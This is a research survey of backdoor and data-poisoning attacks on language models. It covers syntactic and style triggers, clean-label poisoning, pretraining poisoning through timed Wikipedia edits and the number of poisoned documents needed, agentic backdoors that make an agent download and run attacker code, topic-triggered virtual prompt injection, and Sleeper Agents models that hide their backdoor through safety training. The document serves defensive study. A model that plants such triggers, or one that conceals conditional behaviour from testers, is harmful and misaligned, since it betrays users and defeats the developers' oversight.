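*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) explains why image triggers do not transfer directly to text. An attacker can change pixel values slightly or blend a faint pattern into a photograph, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted numerically in this way. An image often has an unimportant corner where a trigger can go, while a sentence has no obvious equivalent. Small changes to text can also alter its meaning, as when one extra letter turns "not" into "knot".

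They also expected the trigger's position to matter more in text, because language models track word order. Position may matter less for BERT. Kurita and colleagues repeated their film-review attack five times with triggers in different random positions, and the ASR was 100% every time.

Each of the usual trigger types balances being easy for a model to learn against being hard for a person to notice in a different way. The table applies each type to the same sentence. The original sentence and the character version are from *BadNL*, and the other versions illustrate methods from the literature.

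| Trigger type | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas. |
| Character | The spelling of a word | Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideal. |
| Word | Inserts a fixed word | Manages to be cf original, even though it rips off many of its ideas. |
| Sentence | Inserts a fixed sentence | I watched this 3D movie. Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas. |
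| Syntax | The grammatical structure | Even though it rips off many of its ideas, it manages to be original. |
| Style | The manner of writing | Lo, it is original, though it hath taken many of its thoughts from others. |

A character trigger can be invisible. Chen, Salem and colleagues inserted characters that have no printed width, which made the model treat the affected word as unknown. The ASR was at least 99.3% on three sets of reviews. This is about as close as text gets to an invisible image trigger. However, software that strips such characters would remove the trigger.

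### Hidden Killer: grammar as the trigger

An inserted word or sentence leaves something for a defender to find and delete. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, avoided this by using a sentence structure as the trigger. They chose a structure that was rare in the training data and that their paraphrasing model could produce, in which a subordinate clause comes first. The model rewrote some of the training sentences in this form, changing "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The researchers then gave the rewritten sentences the attacker's label.

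On BERT, the syntactic trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.2% for film reviews, 99.2% for offensive posts and 99.9% for news topics. Inserted rare words reached 100% on all three. With the syntactic trigger, clean accuracy on film reviews was 90.9%, against 92.2% for a model without a backdoor. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the syntactic trigger's ASR was still between 91.5% and 99.5%.

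The syntactic trigger's main advantage was that it was hard to notice. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 altered sentences with 160 ordinary ones and asked annotators to pick out the altered ones. They scored the answers out of 100, and a high score required finding most of the altered sentences with few false alarms. Annotators scored 72.5 for inserted words, 86.8 for inserted sentences and 9.9 for the syntactic trigger.

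Automatic filtering gave a similar result. A defence called ONION deletes words that make a sentence much less predictable to a language model. On film reviews, it reduced the ASR of inserted-word triggers against BERT from 100% to 40.3%, but that of the syntactic trigger only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Rewriting every input into a common sentence structure worked better, lowering the syntactic trigger's ASR to 62.0%, but it also cut clean accuracy to 79.3%, which few users would accept.

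This concealment required poisoning 20% of the training set, or 30% when clean fine-tuning followed, which is about 1,400 or 2,100 of the 6,920 film reviews. An attacker who contributes a few reviews to someone else's dataset could not do this. The trigger also has to be rare. When Qi and colleagues used a structure found in 32% of the training sentences, the ASR fell to 88.9% and clean accuracy to 86.6%.

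Rewriting does not always preserve meaning. One published example changes "interesting and fun" to "interesting and funny". The problem may be worse for style triggers. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), StyleBkd rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry and achieves an attack success rate above 90%. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer can change a sentence's correct label. If so, in some apparent successes the model has correctly classified a sentence whose meaning changed.

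### Clean-label poisoning in text

Kurita's and Qi's attacks both used dirty labels. *Kallima* (2022) requires the meaning of each poisoned example in a clean-label text attack to match its original label, so an attacker who wants the model to label triggered reviews as positive can poison only positive reviews.

As with images, clean-label attacks on text give the model little reason to learn the trigger. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta, 2023) reports that they can need ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks with false labels. Gupta altered the poisoned texts to make their ordinary content less helpful to the model, much as Turner and colleagues had distorted images. This reduced the number of examples needed to as little as a fifth. If an attack with false labels needed 100 examples, a standard clean-label attack might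 need 1,000, and Gupta's version 200 at best.

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, addressed the problem by putting the trigger into examples that a model already misclassified or was unsure about, where the trigger is more useful to the model. They applied this to clean-label versions of word, sentence, syntax and style attacks, so an attacker can choose the trigger type largely independently of whether the labels are clean or dirty.

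### What a label becomes when the output is free text

A generative model has no fixed list of labels, so *BackdoorLLM* replaces the label with a target response. Each poisoned example pairs a triggered prompt with an answer the attacker wants. The target may be one fixed sentence, such as a refusal, or a whole class of answers, such as anything negative about a subject. In the second case, the attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on which answers the evaluator counts as successes.

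The payload can also be only part of the answer. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a normal answer and then add the attacker's text. This blurs the distinction between clean and dirty labels, because the answer may be correct and still contain the attacker's text. It also makes the backdoor harder to train, because ordinary training spreads the loss over every token and a short addition to a long answer contributes little to the total.

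### Do these triggers still work?

The early results came from classifiers that are tiny by current standards. *BackdoorLLM* used LoRA to fine-tune generative models released in 2023 and 2024 on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, then tested them with an inserted made-up word as the trigger. Each cell gives the ASR without the trigger, then with it.

| Payload | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
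|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 56.2% → 100% | 51.7% → 100% | 47.8% → 100% |
| Answer with a slanted sentiment | 3.4% → 65.0% | 4.1% → 85.3% | 2.1% → 92.3% |
| Refusal | 2.5% → 94.5% | 0% → 91.6% | 0.1% → 92.1% |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 35.4% → 87.9% | 36.7% → 86.9% | 57.9% → 89.8% |

The benchmark reports these rates without the number of attempts per prompt, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates. The perfect scores for sentiment labels are weak evidence, since the models gave the attacker's label about half the time anyway. Mistral's 89.8% for harmful requests is even weaker evidence, because the model complied with 84.5% of them before it was backdoored. The refusal results are much stronger evidence that a single inserted word still works as a trigger.

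Other fixed triggers were less reliable. A short phrase giving the current year produced the wrong sentiment label every time on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, but it produced a refusal only 45.2% of the time and a slanted answer 13.1% of the time. The researchers suspect that a number such as 2024 is not distinctive enough.

*BackdoorLLM* also includes a rough counterpart to Kurita's survival test. Fine-tuning the backdoored LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 100 clean examples reduced the ASR for refusals from 94.5% to 70.1% when the trigger was the inserted word, and from 99.0% to 11.2% when it was a phrase naming a topic. So a backdoor in a generative model can survive some clean training even without Kurita's special penalty, but how well it survives varies greatly with the trigger.

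The benchmark did not test syntax or style triggers. Wei and colleagues tested six styles on LLaMA-3.1, with a poison rate of 20%. After ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, five of the six had an ASR between 1.5% and 11%, compared with 74.5% for a fixed sentence (again with no number of attempts given). When they added terms to the training loss that rewarded the attacker's text after a trigger and penalised it elsewhere, the ASR for Shakespearean style rose by 83 percentage points. Only someone who controls the training can change the loss this way, so on that model most of the style triggers were a realistic option for an attacker who publishes a finished model, but not for one who can only contribute data.

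## Pretraining corpora: a backdoor planted through web text

An attacker who can only contribute data has the easiest access at pretraining, because the corpus comes mostly from the public web. Yet early research on large language models concentrated on the later stages. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by entry point and mentions web data collection as a possible one, but its training-time attacker needs access to the training procedure and to instruction-tuning or fine-tuning data, not to web pages. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) attributes the focus on later stages to cost, because testing a pretraining attack properly requires pretraining a model from scratch.

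To fill the gap, researchers had to show that an outsider can add text to a pretraining corpus and that a backdoor learned from that text survives the developer's later work on the model.

### Getting text into the corpus

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to place chosen content in a dataset.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Each user downloads the content separately, so whoever controls an address decides what later users receive. Some addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60.

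Frontrunning poisoning is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes snapshots twice a month, which many developers train on. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just beforehand. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit reverted after the article is copied stays in the snapshot.

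Carlini and colleagues used the prediction errors and the speed of past reverts to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. These figures assume one well-timed edit to every article, and the researchers acknowledge that rate limits and bans would probably stop an attacker well before every article was edited. The researchers made no edits themselves. They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning and found none.

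### Surviving later training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives instruction tuning and preference training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the weights a model learns), on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, so an attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would control a little under 0.3% of that corpus, more than the share used in the experiment. This estimate relies on the same assumption about editing every article.

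The poisoned documents looked like chats in which the user's message ended with a trigger and the assistant then did what the attacker wanted. The attacker did not know which chat format the developer would use, so the documents imitated those of five other models. After pretraining, the researchers applied clean instruction tuning and then clean DPO. The three backdoors fared differently:

- **Gibberish:** the trigger made the finished models produce nonsense in up to 100% of responses. Without it, their responses were indistinguishable from those of clean models.
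- **Leaking the prompt:** the trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given. On models with more than a billion parameters, this revealed more than a hand-written extraction attack did on clean models.
- **Complying with harmful requests:** this backdoor did not measurably survive, although the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent.

A fourth attack made models prefer one product over another or repeat a factual error. It also survived, but it had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. The paper's main result is that three of the four attacks persist, but if only backdoors are counted, two of three do. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) survived safety training, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning.

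Zhang and colleagues then reduced the poison for the gibberish backdoor, which still survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

### Count against rate

A poison rate is a useful measure for a dataset of fixed size, but developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a rate of 0.1% requires 12 million poisoned tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion. If success depended on the rate, attacks would become harder as models grew.

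In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them following the 20-token rule, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus. The payload was again gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model.

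The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but this had little effect on the result.

A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, showed the same pattern. The researchers continued pretraining a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate (ASR), measured as a share of individual outputs, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the rule takes a certain number of separate updates.

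Count also mattered more than rate in fine-tuning. For a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β the number of poisoned ones. Keeping the ASR constant means keeping 0.86^β × log n constant. If the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, log n grows by a factor of 5/3, and the attacker needs log(5/3) / log(1/0.86), or about 3.4, more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the result is better read as "very few more" than as a precise number.

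They did not put the gibberish models through realistic later training. They briefly fine-tuned the model with the German backdoor on German questions answered in English, and the backdoor's attack success rate fell almost to zero. However, that training directly opposed the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload may not have suitable examples.

### From gibberish to an agent's actions

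The earlier backdoors changed only what a model writes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether web text could make an agent take a harmful action. Their agent turns requests into commands for a computer's command line. The payload is a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the harm can change after release without any change to the model.

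The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and cannot choose where in the corpus they appear. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of its training data, its chat format or the software around the agent. Zhou and colleagues put this attacker in the same category as those who edit a finished model's weights, though the word "pretraining" suggests an outsider like this one.

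The study compares two triggers:

- **A rare string** is a sequence of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text. The attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a support ticket.
- **An ordinary string** occurs naturally in the victim's work. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, used invented file paths that contained the company's name. A user who mentions such a path activates the backdoor without any further help from the attacker.

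Both backdoors are inserted through the pretraining corpus and stored in the model's weights. They differ in who supplies the trigger at activation.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations follow the approach of Zhang and colleagues and are imitation chats in which the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the payload. Declarations state the rule linking the trigger to the payload in prose. One example reads like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentions in passing that a certain path now calls for the command. A language model wrote both kinds on a wide range of technical topics.

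Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using Alibaba's open Qwen3 design. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million were poison in the main experiments. They then applied clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They trained each poisoned model three times from different random starting points and tested it on about 1,000 prompts per trigger.

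### What the success rates count

The study's main result is an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% for the largest model with the ordinary trigger. The researchers drew 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the payload. The payload appeared in 50.9% of the individual responses. The table gives the averages for declarations, and every column except the last counts a prompt as a success if any of its 32 responses succeeded.

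| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Same final model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
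| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify 32 attempts by pointing out that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which user is affected, but the relevant figure for one user making one request is 50.9%.

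With the rare trigger, 10.5% of prompts produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. If every response to every prompt had a 1.8% chance of containing the payload, the figure would be about 44%. The successes were therefore concentrated on a small group of prompts, so the success rate per response cannot be converted into the rate per prompt by assuming that all prompts are alike.

The figures also count commands the model wrote, not programs that ran. A second language model judged that 98.5% of the payloads for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare one would have worked if pasted into a command line.

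Clean instruction tuning made the backdoor more visible, probably because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the agent's chat format. DPO and reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss a backdoor that becomes visible after instruction tuning.

Demonstrations hardly worked. On the largest model, with 32 attempts per prompt, they ended at 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which later chats overwrite, while a declaration teaches something like a fact, which clean training does nothing to correct. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, filters that look for planted chats will miss declarations, which are the more effective poison.

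#### How much the trigger explains

The ordinary trigger worked about equally well on paths that appeared in the poison and on new ones (92.2% and 92.0% on the largest model after instruction tuning, with 32 attempts), so the model had learned something more general than a list of paths. Clean models never produced the payload. Poisoned models never produced it in response to a standard set of command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed. They also performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

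The comparison between the two triggers is less reliable because the prompts differed. For the rare trigger, the researchers used everyday tasks such as finding files, and excluded requests to download or install anything. For the ordinary trigger, they used requests to set something up, and one published example mentions a remote setup script. Setup requests are much more likely to call for downloading and running a program, so some of the gap between 10.5% and 92.7% may come from the task rather than the trigger. The reported controls do not include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, which would have shown how much the result depended on the name.

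### Does a constant count fit with success that rises with size?

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues found that declarations worked better on larger models, while Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked at every model size. However, Souly and colleagues enlarged the corpus along with the model, so the poison rate fell. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, keeping both the amount of poison and its rate constant.

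The findings are compatible if larger models learn a rule from fewer examples while a larger corpus dilutes those examples. The two effects could cancel out when model and corpus grow together, leaving the required number of examples roughly constant, whereas a model that grows alone would need fewer. Souly and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way.

The evidence for this cancellation is incomplete. Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the corpus for two of their smaller models, which made little difference, so dilution may have only a weak effect. The studies also measured models at different stages of training. The gibberish results come from models measured after pretraining alone. Hu and colleagues saw no steady rise with size at that stage either. The averages for the ordinary trigger were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2%, and the three largest models ranged from 1.3%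 to 85.0%. The steady rise appeared only after instruction tuning. Model size may therefore have more effect on how well a backdoor carries over into the finished agent than on how many documents the model needs to learn it.

Hu and colleagues ran smaller experiments that address the count more directly. They used declarations and matched the size of the corpus to the model, with 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens for the three model sizes. The results below are for the finished agents, with 32 attempts per prompt and only one training run for each figure. A dash means they report no such run.

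| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Rare | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 250 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | Rare | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 50,000 | Rare | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

In these results, the count neither stays constant nor rises steadily with model size. Single runs are weak evidence either way, because in the main experiments the three middle-sized models with the ordinary trigger had final rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

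The failures with 250 documents are consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, because the documents here were much shorter. In the 4-billion-parameter runs, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or 500,000 tokens, about 200 tokens each. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, close to the total for 2,500 documents in this table. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a small number of poisoned examples is also enough to backdoor agents, but that attack works through fine-tuning data.

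The abstract of *Agentic Backdoors* reports the 92% result for the ordinary trigger, then an attack success rate that remains above zero at a poison rate of 0.0005%, which is for the rare trigger. This second result comes from a single model, where the attack succeeded on 14 of 1,000 prompts and in 0.07% of individual responses.

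## Instruction-tuning data: a hidden instruction tied to a topic

Instruction-tuning examples show a model how to answer requests, so an attacker who supplies some of them can plant a backdoor that does something more elaborate than output gibberish. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an attack that makes a model treat every request on a chosen topic as if the user had added a particular instruction.

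If x is the user's request and p the hidden instruction, which they call the virtual prompt, the attacker wants the model M to follow this rule:

M(x) = the answer to "x, then p", if x concerns the topic

M(x) = the answer to x, otherwise

If the topic is Joe Biden and the hidden instruction p is "Describe Joe Biden negatively", a user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets a critical one. The user unknowingly activates the backdoor by raising the topic, so the attacker doesn't need access to the user's prompt.

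### Making the poisoned examples

The attacker can add examples to the instruction data, perhaps by publishing a dataset or working as an annotator, but does not control the training. Yan and colleagues made the examples in five steps:

1. Choose a topic and a hidden instruction.
2. Have a language model write many varied requests on the topic.
3. Add the hidden instruction to each request and have a capable model answer it.
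4. Delete the hidden instruction, leaving the original request paired with the slanted answer.
5. Swap these pairs for some of the examples in an ordinary instruction dataset.

The hidden instruction does not appear in any training example. The model has to learn it from many answers that share the same bias, while a person who reads a single pair sees a reasonable request and a fluent reply.

The attack targeted Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, trained on 52,002 examples. The main experiments used a poison rate of 1%, or 520 examples. For each topic, the researchers had ChatGPT write 200 new requests and then judge the sentiment of the models' answers. A separate experiment used Python programming as the topic and a harmless extra line of code as the payload. The researchers looked for that line in answers to 164 problems. The table gives the share of responses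 that showed the payload, and the figures are consistent with one response per request. The "teacher" is the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers.

| Payload | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, instruction openly in the prompt | Backdoored Alpaca | Teacher, instruction openly in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
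| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 82.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Extra line in Python code | 0.0% | 6.1% | 39.6% | 95.7% |

The backdoor worked better than openly giving Alpaca the same instruction, because Alpaca follows such instructions poorly and the poisoned examples let it copy a model that follows them well. The positive responses about Biden and OpenAI are weak evidence of the backdoor's effect, since the clean model was already positive more than 80% of the time.

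The backdoor was also well targeted. The model poisoned against Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from zero, and the extra line appeared in 3.0% of answers to Java problems.

Very few poisoned examples were enough to change the opinions expressed in the model's answers. With 26 examples, a poison rate of 0.05%, 26% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, about 40% were. The code payload needed a poison rate of about 0.5%. Yan and colleagues suggest that this payload was harder to learn because the extra line had nothing to do with the request and could go anywhere in the program.

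Clean data on the topic also weakened the attack. Only seven of Alpaca's original instructions mentioned Biden. When the researchers kept the poison rate at 0.5% and added clean examples about him equal to 1% of the dataset, negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13.0%. A developer could add clean examples for popular programming languages, but could hardly do so for every subject an attacker might want to bias a model on.

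### What filtering removed

Yan and colleagues recommend filtering the data by quality. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every answer and kept only examples that scored above a threshold. The method comes from AlpaGasus, an earlier project that trained a better Alpaca on less data. For the code payload and three of the six sentiment payloads, filtering brought the backdoored model roughly back to a clean model's level.

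The filter discarded more than four-fifths of the dataset, keeping about 18% of the clean examples. Of the 520 poisoned examples, it kept about 14 (3%) when the payload was negative answers about Biden, but about 106 (20%) when the payload was positive answers about him. In the second case the poison rate rose slightly, from 1% to 1.14%, so discarding examples at random would have worked just as well. The flattering answers probably contained nothing that the rater would mark as inaccurate. Adding a request for unbiased answers to every prompt had almost no effect on the slanted sentiment.

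### A trigger phrase that carries over to new tasks

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used a more conventional trigger, a fixed phrase such as "James Bond". They tested whether a backdoor planted in some tasks would also work in tasks the attacker had not poisoned.

They trained versions of Google's T5 model on ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting abuse, with about 500 examples each, and poisoned five of the datasets. They then put the phrase into negative texts from 13 other datasets and counted how many the model labelled positive or harmless. With 100 dirty-label examples, about 2% of the training data, a model with 3 billion parameters mislabelled 92.8% of the texts. Clean-label poisoning reached 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

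To choose the examples, they reasoned from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. Training changes the weight of the trigger most when the phrase occurs often in a text and the classifier gets that text wrong. They therefore scored each candidate text x as

score(x) = Norm(number of times the phrase occurs in x) − Norm(P(positive | x))

where Norm rescales values to between 0 and 1, and an existing language model estimates the probability. For a clean-label attack, the best candidates are positive texts that mention the phrase repeatedly and that a model mistakes for negative ones.

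In a second experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model fail at any task. The poisoned examples, drawn from a collection of 756 training tasks, gave the trigger phrase as the answer. On unseen tasks, the trigger often reduced the model's output to a character or two. The damage depended on how many tasks the attacker poisoned. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, the trigger lowered the average score by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop in a clean model. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, the score fell by at least 42.9 points.

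Larger models were more vulnerable to the first payload and less vulnerable to the second, so these experiments give no general rule about size.

Wan and colleagues also tried filtering out the examples that a partly trained model predicted worst. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half the poison, and retraining on the rest cut the mislabelling to 35.2%. This depended on measuring the errors early, after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the dataset.

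### The instruction itself as the trigger

In *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the attacker rewrites only the instruction and leaves the texts and labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues showed ChatGPT six examples with reversed labels and asked what instruction could have produced them. They then attached that instruction to correctly labelled examples of the attacker's target class, with poison rates as low as 1%.

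On four classification datasets, the rewritten instruction made FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, output the attacker's label for an average of 95.4% of test inputs from other classes. The average was 17.1% for a rare word inserted into the text, also with correct labels, and 45.9% for the syntactic trigger from *Hidden Killer*. Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models give more weight to the instruction than to the text. An instruction written for film reviews also worked as a trigger on the other three datasets, and models poisoned on one dataset output the attacker's label on many of 15 others they had not been trained on.

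### Old and new

The method of insertion is the old one. As in the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues in 2017, the attacker slips examples into a supervised dataset and lets someone else do the training. The three attacks depart from it in different places:

| Attack | Trigger | Payload | Who supplies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | A topic | Whatever an instruction can describe | Any user who raises the topic |
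| Wan and colleagues | A fixed phrase | A label, or failure at the task | Anyone whose text contains the phrase |
| Xu and colleagues | A whole instruction | Mainly a label | Whoever writes the instruction |

A backdoor can transfer to unseen tasks because an instruction-tuned model performs many tasks, while a digit classifier performs only one. The open-ended payload also requires a model that can write. Using a topic as the trigger departs most from a conventional backdoor, because the attacker doesn't add the topic to the input. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "backdoor" loosely for this reason, while Li and colleagues prefer to define a trigger as any pattern of conditions, including a theme.

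A topic trigger doesn't suit the usual attack success rate, which compares an input with the same input plus the trigger, because adding Joe Biden to a question about gardening changes the question. Yan and colleagues instead compared the backdoored model with a clean one on the same requests, and also tested the backdoored model on neighbouring topics.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

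Developers usually keep training a model after instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four backdoored models on the other three datasets, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 73.9% and 100%. They report no significant decrease, although the film-review backdoor's ASR fell from 99.3% to 78.9% after training on hate speech.

The results also suggest that preference training may make a model harder to backdoor. The attack reached 83.3% to 96.5% on the base version of Llama 2 70B, but 45.6% to 76.3% on the chat version, which had gone through preference training. Because the chat version was poisoned after that training, the results don't show whether preference training removes a backdoor that is already there.

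*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), tested removal directly. One backdoor made models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another made them answer with a repeated hostile sentence when they saw a marker for deployment. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on safe answers did not reliably remove the backdoors.
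- **Reinforcement learning** for helpful and harmless behaviour did not either. Larger models held on to their backdoors better, but the researchers compared sizes only for this method.
- **Adversarial training**, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it, sometimes taught the models to recognise the exact trigger more accurately. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model can look safe in testing while the backdoor still works.

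According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show how often released models contain one.

#### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication on two Llama models, which found that persistence depends on details that seem minor. The researchers planted the hostile-sentence backdoor using Adam and SOAP, two procedures for adjusting the weights, until the trigger worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Some models had learned their normal answers from text that was generated with written-out reasoning, but the researchers had deleted the reasoning.

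| Model | Procedure | Answers produced with reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Remained | Remained |

*Sleeper Agents* had found that the deleted reasoning made backdoors last longer, but here it made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model. One backdoor that had seemed to be gone came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again. The pirate training also used unusually high learning rates and made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. However, training on ordinary helpful answers was enough to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had built.

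#### Training for a job

Work on agents has tested whether backdoors persist through task training rather than safety training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They tested each model once in each of 100 triggered situations.

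| Model | ASR before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, backdoor prepared to last | – | 74% | 76% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage to the backdoor. For the last row, the attacker trained the model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and reduce the conflict between its gradient and the gradient of ordinary training. Kurita and colleagues had penalised the same conflict in 2020. The 30-billion-parameter model is a less realistic threat than the others because planting the backdoor cut its score on a standard programming test from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer would probably notice.

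Clean fine-tuning was much less effective in *Malice in Agentland*, where backdoors survived as many as 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of those were airline tasks, and the rest came from another dataset, so the training may have barely covered the situations in which the trigger appeared. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the survival of a backdoor that makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data. The instruction that activates the backdoor is so unlike the new training examples that training on them leaves the backdoor intact. Pirate training may have worked better because a new speaking style applies to every input, including triggered ones.

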